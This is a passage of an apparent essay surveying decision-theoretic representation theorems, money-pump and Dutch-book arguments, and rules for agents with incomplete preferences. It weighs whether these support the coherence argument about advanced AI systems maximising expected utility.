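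Savage needed six axioms. The agent's ranking of acts must be complete and transitive. When comparing two acts, the agent must ignore any states in which they have the same outcome. This is the sure-thing principle, which resembles independence. To keep beliefs separate from desires, the agent's ranking of outcomes must not depend on the state, and the size of a prize must not affect which event it would rather bet on. The agent must have at least one strict preference. It must also be possible to divide the world into events so unlikely that changing an act's outcome in any one of them would not overturn a given strict preference. Savage proved that an agent who satisfies these axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point.

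Savage's approach requires the agent to rank every conceivable assignment of outcomes to states, including impossible ones. For example, if "I drink lemonade in hot weather" is an outcome, some act has to produce it in cold weather (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). His sure-thing principle is reasonable only if the agent's choice does not affect how likely the states are. Someone deciding whether to give up smoking can't treat their lifespan as a state, because smoking affects it.

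The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided both problems by letting agents rank propositions, including propositions about their own actions. In his theory, the desirability of a proposition p is an average over the different ways it could be true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

Here P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of pᵢ given that p is true. The smoker averages over long and short lives, weighting each by its probability given that they smoke, and then does the same for giving up.

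The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem in the 1960s. Besides completeness, transitivity and continuity, he assumed that if two propositions cannot both be true, the agent ranks "one or the other" no higher than the better of them and no lower than the worse. He also needed a technical condition that makes it possible to infer from preferences when two propositions are equally probable. Jeffrey admitted that this axiom "is there because we need it". Preferences that satisfy these conditions can be represented as maximising desirability, but they may not fix the probabilities, because two probability functions can fit the same preferences and still differ on which of two propositions is more likely. Neither Savage's theorem nor Bolker's involves dominated strategies.

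Cox's theorem, named after the physicist Richard Cox, is about beliefs and does not involve preferences or dominated strategies. It starts with numerical degrees of belief and assumes, among other things, that the order in which an agent receives information does not affect the beliefs it ends up with. It follows that these degrees of belief behave like probabilities, perhaps after a change of scale.

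The complete class theorem grew out of the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. It concerns policies, which are rules for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. In the simplest, finite version of the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all the states.

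Suppose a farmer with no forecast can plant a crop worth 4 in a wet year and 0 in a dry year, a crop worth 0 in a wet year and 4 in a dry year, or a hardy crop worth 1 in either. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two gives an expected value of 2 in either kind of year, so planting the hardy crop is a dominated policy. As the theorem implies, the hardy crop is not the best choice at any probability of a wet year. If it were worth 3, it would be undominated and would be the best choice whenever the chance of a wet year was between 1/4 and 3/4.

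This is the closest any of these theorems comes to the first step of the coherence argument, but the example assumes utilities from the start, since the numbers 4, 0 and 1 are how much the farmer values each harvest. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, points out more generally that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. It shows that, to avoid dominated policies, an agent with such preferences must act as if it had probabilities, but it gives no reason for an agent with incomplete preferences to complete them.

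### What a representation does not show

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to agents that satisfy its axioms. It does not show that any agent will or should satisfy them, and it would still be true if every agent violated independence.

Deriving a utility function from an agent's consistent choices does not show that the agent seeks utility. For this reason, Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, thinks the usual advice to maximise expected utility is misleading. An agent that violates the axioms has no utility function to maximise, while one that satisfies them is already maximising its utility function. Dreier's advice is to "attend to the axioms" instead. Dreier allows that "utility" can have other meanings. An economist predicting what corporations do might use it to mean profit, and the claim that corporations maximise utility would then be a factual claim that could be false.

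*Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* is more favourable to the theorems, presenting them as the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility. They derive the principle from weaker and more intuitive constraints. This is compatible with what Dreier says. Someone who finds all four axioms convincing has a good reason to choose like an expected utility maximiser, and may well be surprised by how much they have agreed to, but the theorem's persuasive force still comes entirely from the axioms.

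The same choices also fit more than one description, as Thoma noted. We can say that the agent in the raffle maximises average utility, with the piano at 1, the bicycle at 0.7 and the umbrella at 0, or equally that it minimises average disappointment, with the prizes at 0, 0.3 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accepts that another formula might match an agent's psychology better, but suggests that expected utility is usually the best explanation of preferences that satisfy Savage's axioms. That inference is reasonable for people, who have beliefs and desires, but much weaker for an unfamiliar machine.

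### Are there any coherence theorems?

Writers on AI risk often refer to "coherence theorems", and some include von Neumann and Morgenstern's result among them. Thornley collects many such passages and argues that no coherence theorems exist. He defines a coherence theorem as a theorem showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. He examines the theorems above and concludes that none of them shows this.

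Thornley also examines a 2007 paper in which Omohundro set out to derive expected utility from avoiding vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Thornley finds that Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity. Omohundro in effect assumed that an agent can put all its options in a single order if its preferences contain no cycles. An agent with a preferential gap between the piano and the bicycle cannot do this, even though its preferences need not contain a cycle.

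Several readers replied that Thornley had defined the term too narrowly. Yudkowsky, whose essay on the subject Thornley quotes, had described a large family of results that link avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency. One commenter proposed a looser definition, covering any proof that an agent which follows certain principles will have a certain property. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem meets this definition. The same commenter compared Thornley's title to a claim that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem do not always hold.

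Thornley was happy to let others use the term "coherence theorem" broadly enough to include the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but replied that the argument would still fail. Coherence theorems would then exist, but they wouldn't show that agents which fail to maximise expected utility will pursue dominated strategies.

The commenter also doubted that many people held the view Thornley was attacking, because a powerful AI system could easily violate the axioms in one trivial respect that never came up in practice. Thornley replied that he was denying a weaker claim, namely that some theorem shows that every agent which cannot be represented as an expected utility maximiser will pursue a dominated strategy in *at least one* possible situation. The objection that such a situation might never arise is a separate one.

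Thornley seems to be right about the logic, and his critics seem to be right about ordinary usage. The first step of the coherence argument could still be true without a theorem, but its defenders are left with money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about how an agent plans and what it knows about future trades.

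## Sure-loss arguments against cyclic preferences and some attitudes to risk

A money-pump argument is an argument that certain preferences are irrational because some trades would lead an agent with those preferences to pay for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives one for each of the four axioms, although he admits that the one for continuity falls slightly short.

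### The classic pump

In one of Gustafsson's examples, someone can have coffee with one lump of sugar (A), two lumps (B) or three (C). They can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and in both cases they prefer the cup with less sugar. But they can taste the difference between one and three, and in that case they prefer the sweeter cup. So they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle.

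Suppose the drinker starts with A. A dealer offers C in exchange for A and a cent. The drinker prefers C, so they accept. The dealer then offers B for C and a cent, and finally A for B and a cent. The drinker accepts both times and ends with the cup they started with, three cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

The drinker could avoid losing money by never paying for a swap. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up some small amount of something they value to get it, so if a cent is too much, the dealer can ask for less.

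Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first money pump in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Their Mr S. can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when it costs him $500 in salary, but not when it costs $1,000. His department head charges him $25 each time he switches to a job he prefers. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's main point was that Mr S. cannot choose rationally, rather than that he loses money. They held that a rational choice selects an option to which the chooser prefers no other, and whichever job Mr S. takes, he prefers one of the others.

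### Seeing the trades coming

Mr S. doesn't know what the department head will offer next, and losing money to someone who knows more than you do doesn't show that you are irrational. Gustafsson therefore requires the agent to know the whole series of offers in advance. The coffee drinker's options then form a tree, in which only the last swap needs to cost anything.

```
Offer 1: swap A for C
├─ refuse → A
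└─ accept → Offer 2: swap C for B
            ├─ refuse → C
            └─ accept → Offer 3: swap B for A, less a cent
                        ├─ refuse → B
                        └─ accept → A, less a cent
```

The outcome depends on how the drinker plans. A *myopic* drinker treats each offer as if it were the last, so they accept all three and lose a cent.

A *naive* chooser picks a result they like from the whole tree and starts towards it, without asking whether they will later abandon the plan. Cyclic preferences leave no single best result, but suppose the drinker settles on B. They accept the first two offers and intend to refuse the third. But once they hold B, they prefer A minus a cent to B, so they accept the third offer too.

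A *sophisticated* chooser predicts their own later choices and takes them into account. They use backward induction, starting from the last choice in the tree. At offer 3 the drinker would accept, because they prefer A less a cent to B. Accepting offer 2 would therefore leave them with A less a cent. They prefer C to that, so they would refuse offer 2. Accepting offer 1 would then leave them with C, which they prefer to A. The sophisticated drinker therefore makes the first swap, refuses the second, and pays nothing.

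A *resolute* chooser adopts a plan and sticks to it, even when they would otherwise prefer to do something else. A resolute drinker can aim for B and then turn down offer 3, or decide at the start to refuse every offer.

The philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that an agent with foresight can avoid the classic money pump in this way. For some years the money-pump argument seemed to apply only to agents that do not look ahead.

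### A pump for agents that look ahead

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, avoids Schick's objection by using a dealer who repeats an offer whenever the agent refuses it. A sophisticated agent with cyclic preferences pays this dealer. But backward induction here requires the agent to predict what it would do after making an irrational choice, and an agent that has just behaved irrationally may well have reason to doubt that it will behave rationally next time.

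Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed this weakness by putting the payment first:

```
Offer 1: pay a cent to keep A, with no more offers
├─ accept → A, less a cent
└─ refuse → Offer 2: swap A for B
            ├─ accept → B
            └─ refuse → Offer 3: swap A for C
                        ├─ accept → C
                        └─ refuse → A
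```

At offer 3 the drinker would take C, because they prefer it to A. Refusing offer 2 therefore leads to C, and they prefer B to C, so they would accept offer 2. This means that refusing offer 1 leads to B. They prefer A less a cent to B, so they pay the cent at offer 1, although they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

Every choice that backward induction recommends in this tree ends the trading, so the drinker needs to trust their own judgement only at points they can reach by choosing rationally. Suppose refusing offer 1 could be rational. The drinker would then still be rational at offer 2. If refusing offer 2 were also rational, they would still be rational at offer 3 and would take C there. But they prefer B to C, so refusing offer 2 is irrational, and they would take B. They also prefer A less a cent to B, so refusing offer 1 is irrational too, which contradicts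 the assumption.

The losses can be large. Suppose that, however much the drinker has to pay, they would always pay a cent more for the next cup in the cycle. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a long series of such offers in which the drinker pays over a million dollars at the first step to keep A. Few coffee drinkers have preferences like that, but a loss of one cent is enough for the argument. In *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, Gustafsson (2024) retells the upfront pump using only such words, and notes that some recent writers still think foresight is enough to avoid being pumped.

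### What these pumps assume

The upfront pump has a fixed series of offers, and the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. Gustafsson's argument from it also relies on the following assumptions:

- The agent would pay some small price for anything it strictly prefers.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
- Only the options an agent can still reach bear on what it is rational to choose now.
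- The agent uses backward induction, at least at points it can reach without choosing irrationally.
- Someone could actually make such a series of offers.
- If preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Resolute choice conflicts with the third assumption, since a resolute agent lets an earlier plan affect a later choice. Gustafsson thinks the idea loses its appeal once its defenders explain how the agent sticks to the plan. If the drinker refuses C at offer 3 while still preferring it, all things considered, they act against their current preference, which he thinks is irrational. If adopting the plan changes what they prefer, they avoid the sure loss by giving up the cycle, and the argument has succeeded. If the plan makes them unable to accept C, then they were able to bind themselves at the start, like Odysseus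 tied to the mast, and the original tree did not contain that option.

The last possibility is that the drinker cares about keeping to the plan, or about not being a dealer's victim. Gustafsson replies that the plan has no further purpose by offer 3, and that caring about it for its own sake is like caring about a sunk cost. This reply depends on a view about what it is rational to care about, which decision theory normally leaves to the agent, as Gustafsson acknowledges. Someone who values keeping their word to themselves might reasonably disagree with him.

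Critics also object that money-pump arguments would count even a preference for more money over less as irrational, because a dealer with an infinite series of offers can lead an agent with that preference to a loss. Each offer adds a little more money, but an agent that accepts them all has to return everything and pay a fee. Gustafsson answers that an agent with foresight can't be rationally required to accept every offer, because it would then foresee the loss and refuse the first. He admits that such an agent will still miss out on some money whatever it does. He therefore treats paying for what one could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but not missing a gain.

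The money pumps so far work only against cycles of strict preference, but transitivity can fail in other ways. Someone might be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefer three to one. Gustafsson had extended the argument to such people by offering them lotteries that yield each cup in a different state of the world, arranged so that their preferences among the lotteries form a cycle. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, objects that this does not always work, because people's preferences may depend on the state. He gives the example of a climber who does not yet know how fit he will be next year. If he is very fit, three mountains will seem equally dull, and if he is very unfit, they will seem equally horrendous. He will prefer one to another only if his fitness is fair. No arrangement of lotteries over those three states gives him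 cyclic preferences.

### Pumping a cautious agent

The same method applies to independence. The cautious agent in the raffle preferred a guaranteed bicycle to an 80 per cent chance of a piano and a 20 per cent chance of an umbrella. It reversed that preference when a coin toss gave it an even chance of the piano whichever option it chose.

Suppose this agent holds a ticket that wins the piano if a coin lands heads and enters the 80 per cent draw if it lands tails. The agent scores the ticket at 0.81. A dealer offers to leave the agent alone for a small fee. If the agent refuses and the coin lands tails, the dealer will offer it the bicycle in place of the draw. The agent knows it will accept, because it scores the bicycle at 0.7 and the draw at 0.64. Refusing to pay therefore gives it an even chance of the piano or the bicycle, which it scores at only 0.775. So it pays, although it could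 have kept its ticket for free by refusing both offers.

This pump needs no assumptions beyond those listed above, but it rules out only outright reversals. Gustafsson derives expected utility theory from a stronger version of independence. To defend that version, he also has to assume that preferences are complete and transitive, and that attaching a cost to one possible result makes a lottery worse. He defends completeness with separate pumps, which the next section discusses.

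The most famous objection to independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. Imagine a draw with 100 numbered balls and four possible tickets:

| Ticket | Ball 1 | Balls 2–11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| L4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

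Many people prefer L1 to L2, because they don't want to risk a certain million. They also prefer L4 to L3, because both will probably pay nothing and L4 has the larger prize. No utility function fits these two preferences. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Preferring L1 to L2 requires

u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1)

and therefore 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5). Preferring L4 to L3 requires exactly the opposite inequality. L1 and L2 pay the same on balls 12 to 100, and so do L3 and L4. On the first eleven balls, the choice between L1 and L2 is identical to the choice between L3 and L4.

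The raffle pump may not work on someone with these preferences, because they may have no view about the first eleven balls taken alone. Gustafsson gives another pump. Suppose the agent holds a gamble that yields L3 if a coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. The dealer first offers to go away for $100. If the agent refuses, the dealer waits for the coin to land and then offers, for $200, to exchange L3 for L4 if it landed heads, or L2 for L1 if it landed tails. Assume that the agent's preferences are strong enough for it to accept either exchange. Refusing the first offer then gets the agent L4 on heads or L1 on tails, less $200.

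The original coin toss and the coin toss between L4 and L1 both give a 5 per cent chance of $5 million, a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. The agent can therefore see that its later choices will cost it $200 and gain it nothing, so it pays $100 now to prevent them. It could have kept the original coin toss for free by refusing every offer.

Besides the listed assumptions, this pump requires that an agent never prefer one gamble to another that offers the same prizes with the same chances at a lower cost. Buchak, who defends Allais's preferences, accepts a stronger principle than this, so her disagreement with Gustafsson must be about planning. Thoma objected in 2020 that the argument combines two standards: that an agent should do what it most prefers at each moment, and that it should do well by the preferences it had at the start. Gustafsson replies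 that these standards never conflict for an expected utility maximiser, and that an agent forced to violate one of them is irrational, which is what he set out to show. His reply seems hasty, because someone who accepts only one of the standards has no reason to think that violating the other is a mistake.

Continuity is harder to defend with a sure-loss argument. An agent that considers money only when the risk of death is equal will pay a dollar for even a tiny reduction in that risk. But the dealer must reduce the risk at least slightly, so the agent gets something it values in return. Gustafsson mentions a way of ranking lotteries that violates continuity, satisfies the other three axioms and never leads to a sure loss. So even if all his other pumps work, avoiding sure losses is not quite enough to make an agent an expected utility maximiser.

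### Agents that avoid unclear odds

All the agents above know the probabilities. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a different attitude to risk, using two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in the first urn are red, but you don't know the proportion in the second. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. They are ambiguity-averse, meaning they prefer not to depend on events whose chances are unclear.

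Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, prove that such an agent faces a preference reversal it can foresee, which exposes it to a money pump. Someone will draw a ball from each urn, and the agent can learn whether the two balls match in colour, but not which colour they are. If they match, a bet on red from the known urn pays the same as a bet on red from the unknown urn, so the agent has no reason to prefer the known urn.

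If the colours match, the two bets on red pay the same, and so do the two bets on black, so the agent's preference for the known urn disappears. If the colours differ, the agent may no longer prefer the known urn for a bet on red, in which case its original preference about red disappears or reverses whatever it learns. If it does still prefer the known urn for red, it must now prefer the *unknown* urn for black, because red from the known urn wins exactly when black from the unknown urn does, and red from the unknown urn wins exactly when black from the known urn does. Its original preference about black then disappears if the colours match and reverses if they differ.

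Suppose the reversal concerns red. The agent holds a ticket on red from the known urn and owes the dealer $1. The dealer offers to leave for another dollar. If the agent refuses, the dealer will reveal whether the colours match, then offer to cancel the debt if the agent switches to the unknown urn. Whatever the agent learns, it will accept, because it will then like the unknown urn at least as much as the known one and will want the debt cancelled. Refusing therefore amounts to betting on the unknown urn from the start. If the agent would give up more than $2 to avoid that bet, it will pay the second dollar to avoid learning a fact it could have learned for free.

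The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after it learns something, and that its preferences over outcomes never change. The agent knows all this and knows what it will face. Once it has learned a fact, it ignores what its options would have yielded in the possibilities that this fact rules out. It always dislikes an added cost, but if it strictly prefers one option to another, it still does when some small cost is added to the preferred option. It is a sophisticated chooser at points it can reach rationally, though Elga and Gustafsson give a variant for naive and myopic agents.

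These assumptions are weaker than those of earlier results. In particular, the proof does not assume Savage's sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's examples seem to refute. It does not cover agents whose dislike of ambiguity is a preferential gap or those that count ambiguity only as a tie-breaker. A resolute agent could also still refuse to switch. Elga and Gustafsson also say that calling these agents irrational requires showing that agents with suitable preferences escape such pumps, and answering many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability.

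### Dutch books

Dutch book arguments are the corresponding arguments about beliefs. The philosopher Alan Hajek defines a Dutch book as a set of bets that an agent buys or sells at prices that guarantee a net loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51. It will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and the same for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will win, so an agent that buys both pays $1.02 and gets back $1.

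The agent considers each bet fair on its own, but the two together guarantee a loss. Foresight and resolve can't prevent this, because the bookmaker can sell both bets at once. The argument assumes that the agent's degrees of belief determine the prices at which it will bet. Dutch books of this kind support the view that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, but they don't restrict what the agent wants.

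The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains how a merely possible loss could show that something is wrong with an agent's beliefs. He compares any agent whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability with an imaginary agent that has the same beliefs but cares only about the money in whatever deal is in front of it. If a bookmaker offers the imaginary agent bets that guarantee a loss, it accepts them and loses money it was trying to keep. Its aims and its way of deciding are both in order, so the fault must lie in its beliefs, which the first agent shares.

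### Irrational, or unlikely to exist

Gustafsson's conclusion is about rationality, and he says that it does not depend on how often an agent would meet such a dealer. The second step of the coherence argument is a forecast that advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies. How often such dealers appear matters a great deal to that forecast, because an agent with cyclic preferences loses nothing if nobody ever makes the relevant offers.

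An agent that does meet a dealer can keep its money without becoming coherent. It might refuse any trade that completes a pump. The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a more careful rule, under which the agent avoids, where it can, any option that may lead to a result it would not have chosen from the full list. This rule defeats the upfront pump, since nobody would choose A less a cent from a list that included A. Gustafsson designed a more complicated pump to exploit agents that follow the rule. He also argues that following it in the upfront pump is irrational. Ahmed answers that even if it is, the agent has not lost any money. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant to his question, which is fair, but whether an agent loses money is what matters for predicting which agents will survive.

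An agent may also change its preferences when it notices the losses. Gustafsson cites evidence that people don't let others pump them indefinitely, and suggests that those who revise their preferences have learned the argument's lesson. The coherence argument depends on this kind of escape, because it removes the cycle. Evidence that agents rarely lose money to pumps does not show that they have revised their preferences.

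Selection may even favour a disposition that a dealer could exploit. In *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, Galeazzi and Rich (2026) found in evolutionary simulations of strategic interaction that sensitivity to ambiguity can be adaptive, especially when agents have to coordinate. If those agents meet Elga and Gustafsson's conditions, a dealer could still take their money, but their disposition does well in the situations they usually face.

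### What the pump leaves unexplained

Even as an argument about rationality, the pump may only show that cyclic preferences can be expensive. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* (2014), points out that Davidson and his colleagues used the department head merely to put a price on Mr S.'s choices, which would have been irrational even if nobody had charged him. For Piper the fault is inconsistency. Mr S. prefers the full professorship to the associate one and the associate one to the assistant one, so by transitivity he should prefer the full professorship to the assistant one, but he prefers the assistant one. This account identifies the fault clearly but assumes transitivity, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that axiom.

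Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, similarly argues that if Mr S. can avoid the loss by foresight or resolve and still be irrational, the possibility of loss is at most a symptom of his irrationality. The philosopher David Lewis took this view of Dutch books. He wrote that sneaky bookmakers are rare and that one can always refuse to deal with them. He thought the victim's real fault is to hold two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

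In 2013 Gustafsson tried to show what is wrong with cyclic preferences without relying on trades. If the department head offers Mr S. all three jobs at once, he will prefer another job to whichever one he takes. Levy replies that preferences between pairs need not settle how someone chooses from three options. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing, but not when the only alternative is sightseeing. Faced with all three, he can happily choose Rome. One might say that staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from staying at home without cowardice, in which case Maurice's preferences aren't cyclic. Levy accepts that redescribing the outcomes can't excuse every cycle, but argues that even someone with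 genuinely cyclic preferences could choose from the three at random, or by some other rule, and be content.

Piper goes further and claims that a single choice can't reveal a cycle, because whatever Mr S. picks is by definition what he most prefers. This assumes that preferences are nothing more than choices, a view Piper attributes to Davidson and his colleagues. But they thought it generally more plausible to treat preferences as lasting dispositions, with choices as evidence for them. Someone can have three conflicting dispositions at once, just as a matchstick can be both brittle and flammable without anyone snapping or burning it.

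In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) explains what is wrong with incoherence without appealing to a dealer. She argues that the core requirements of decision theory serve an agent's ends only if the agent wants its choice dispositions to be stable over time and across contexts. On this view, Mr S. has a reason to give up his cycle if he wants to settle on a job and stay content with it, but decision theory gives him no reason to do so otherwise.

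## Whether a rational agent must rank every pair of options

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all require the agent's preferences to be complete. His pump against cycles of strict preference does not, but an agent can avoid such cycles and still be far from maximising expected utility. If a capable agent can leave some options unranked without losing anything, most of the sure-loss case for expected utility fails.

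### Ties and gaps

One argument holds that completeness is true by definition, because an agent offered two options has to take one of them. If it reliably takes the same one, it prefers that one, and if its choice varies, it is indifferent. Thornley replies that an agent's choice can vary either because it is indifferent or because it has no ranking of the two options, and that slightly improving one option shows which reason applies.

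If an agent is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one of them, however small, will make the agent prefer it. For example, if an agent is indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills, and someone adds a dollar to one pot, the agent will take that pot. Now suppose a person must choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. Adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. This person has a preferential gap, which means that they don't like either option at least as much as the other, and that at least some small improvements or losses leave this unchanged.

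Aumann, who doubted the completeness axiom, gave an example with drinks. Someone prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if the lottery will probably yield coffee, and prefers the lottery if it will probably yield tea. The agent in the raffle had a single threshold, but this person's preference need not switch at an exact probability. Over a range of probabilities, the person may have no ranking of the two options.

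The completeness axiom requires only that a rational agent would arrive at a ranking of any two options if it compared them. Gustafsson compares such an agent to a calculator, which can work out the sum of any two numbers on demand without storing every sum.

Philosophers often use small improvements to argue that people have gaps in their preferences. If the person were indifferent between the egg and the album, and preferred the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, then by transitivity they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. They have no such preference, so they were not indifferent. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, objects that someone who is sure that preferences are complete can instead conclude that the person is indifferent between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, and that transitivity fails, as it did for the coffee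 drinker who could not taste one extra lump of sugar. The argument therefore persuades only those who already trust transitivity more than completeness. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the arguments need not cast doubt on the possibility of rational choice, and arguably do so only if preferences are complete.

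A third possible reading is that someone torn between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer has a complete but indeterminate ranking, so there is no fact about which career comes first. The difference between indeterminate and incomplete preferences affects the other axioms. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity works if rational preferences can be indeterminate but must be complete, and fails if they can be incomplete.

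### Several utility functions instead of one

As with the piano and the bicycle, it takes a set of utility functions to represent a gap. Two are enough for the egg and the album:

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Egg plus $1 | 11 | 6 |
| Egg | 10 | 5 |
| Egg less $1 | 9 | 4 |
| Album | 5 | 10 |

Both functions rank the three versions of the egg in the same order, so the agent prefers more money with the egg to less. The functions rank the egg and the album differently, so the agent doesn't rank them. Adding or removing one dollar from the egg doesn't make the rankings match, but adding six dollars would, because the second function would then give the egg a score of 11. An agent is indifferent between two options only if every function in the set scores them equally. If the set contains just one function, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

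The same method reproduces Aumann's example. Both functions assign 1 to tea and 0 to coffee, but one assigns 0.4 to cocoa and the other 0.6. Both rank the cocoa above the lottery if the chance of tea is below 40 per cent, and the lottery above the cocoa if it is above 60 per cent, but their rankings differ in between.

*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* treats such a set as the agent's unresolved uncertainty. One can also think of it as a committee that ranks one option above another only when its members agree. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has developed the committee picture, in which an agent consists of subagents that each have a utility function.

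### A loss the agent may take but need not

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for gaps in 1997. Write A for the egg, A− for the egg less a dollar and B for the album. The agent prefers A to A− and has no ranking of B against either. It starts with A and knows that a dealer will make these offers:

```
Offer 1: swap A for B
├─ refuse → A
└─ accept → Offer 2: swap B for A−
            ├─ refuse → B
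            └─ accept → A−
```

The agent does not prefer A to B, so it may accept the first offer. It does not prefer B to A− either, so it may accept the second. If it accepts both, it ends up with the egg but has lost a dollar it could have kept.

But the agent's preferences do not require it to accept both offers. It can refuse either one without acting against any preference, and one refusal avoids the loss. The coffee drinker with cyclic preferences was in a worse position because, at every step of the upfront pump, they preferred some option to avoiding the loss. Gustafsson calls Chang's pump non-forcing and adds that it is a poor scheme for the dealer, who may end up with an egg instead of an album.

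An agent that picks at random whenever it has no preference will still sometimes lose a dollar. To rule out that loss, it needs a rule for choosing between options it doesn't rank.

### Rules for choosing without a ranking

Wentworth's proposal is that the agent trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. In Chang's pump, it then refuses the album and keeps the egg. The weakness appears in the mirror-image tree, where the second offer is an improved egg, A+, which comes with an extra dollar:

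```
Offer 1: swap A for B
├─ refuse → A
└─ accept → Offer 2: swap B for A+
            ├─ refuse → B
            └─ accept → A+
```

The agent again refuses the first offer because it doesn't prefer the album, so it keeps A and never gets the chance to take A+, which is strictly better. This strategy is also dominated, although Gustafsson does not treat missing a gain as a sign of irrationality.

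Thornley's rule is that an agent that has turned down an option should never later choose anything worse than it. An agent that follows this rule and swaps A for B in Chang's pump has turned down A, so it will not take A−. It ends up with either the egg or the album, and loses nothing.

He also argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the rule requires it to take C. This could go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that could foresee both results would have taken A.

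On its own, this rule does not help with the mirror-image tree, because an agent that refuses the first offer has turned down only the album. Thornley's fuller version, the Caprice Rule, also covers options the agent could still get. An agent that knows it could get A+ by trading will not settle for A, so it accepts the first offer and then takes either A+ or B.

Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), states a similar rule formally and proves theorems about it. The agent lists its available plans and discards any whose result is worse than another's. It also discards any plan whose result it ranks equal to one already discarded, which matters only if its preferences are not fully transitive. If several acceptable plans remain, it avoids those that were worse than another plan available at an earlier stage. In Chang's pump, the agent may aim for A or B but not for A−. If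 it accepts the first offer, A− and B are both acceptable among the remaining options, but A− is worse than A, which was available earlier, so the agent keeps B.

| Rule | Possible results in Chang's pump | Possible results in the mirror-image tree |
|---|---|---|
| Pick at random when there is no preference | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Wentworth's rule | A | A |
| Thornley's first rule | A or B | A, B or A+ |
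| Thornley's fuller rule | A or B | B or A+ |
| Petersen's rule | A or B | B or A+ |

Petersen does not assume that preferences are transitive. The theorems need only a weaker condition: there must be no loop in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one of them. The agent's preferences must also stay the same as it moves through the tree. Given this much, the results depend on how it plans:

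- If there are no chance events, no series of trades can force an agent into a sure loss, even if it never looks ahead.
- A naive agent that follows the rule never ends up with a dominated result when there are no chance events. The same holds with chance events if their probabilities do not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
- A sophisticated agent, which predicts its own later choices, does not need that restriction on probabilities. It does need the clause about plans beaten at an earlier stage, since Petersen shows that foresight without it can still lead to a dominated result.

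A resolute agent, which picks a plan and sticks to it, avoids dominated results more or less automatically.

### Gustafsson's forcing pump

All these rules except Wentworth's let an option that is no longer available affect a later choice. Gustafsson rejects this, as he does for resolute choice. In his view, neither keeping the album nor taking A− is irrational at the second offer.

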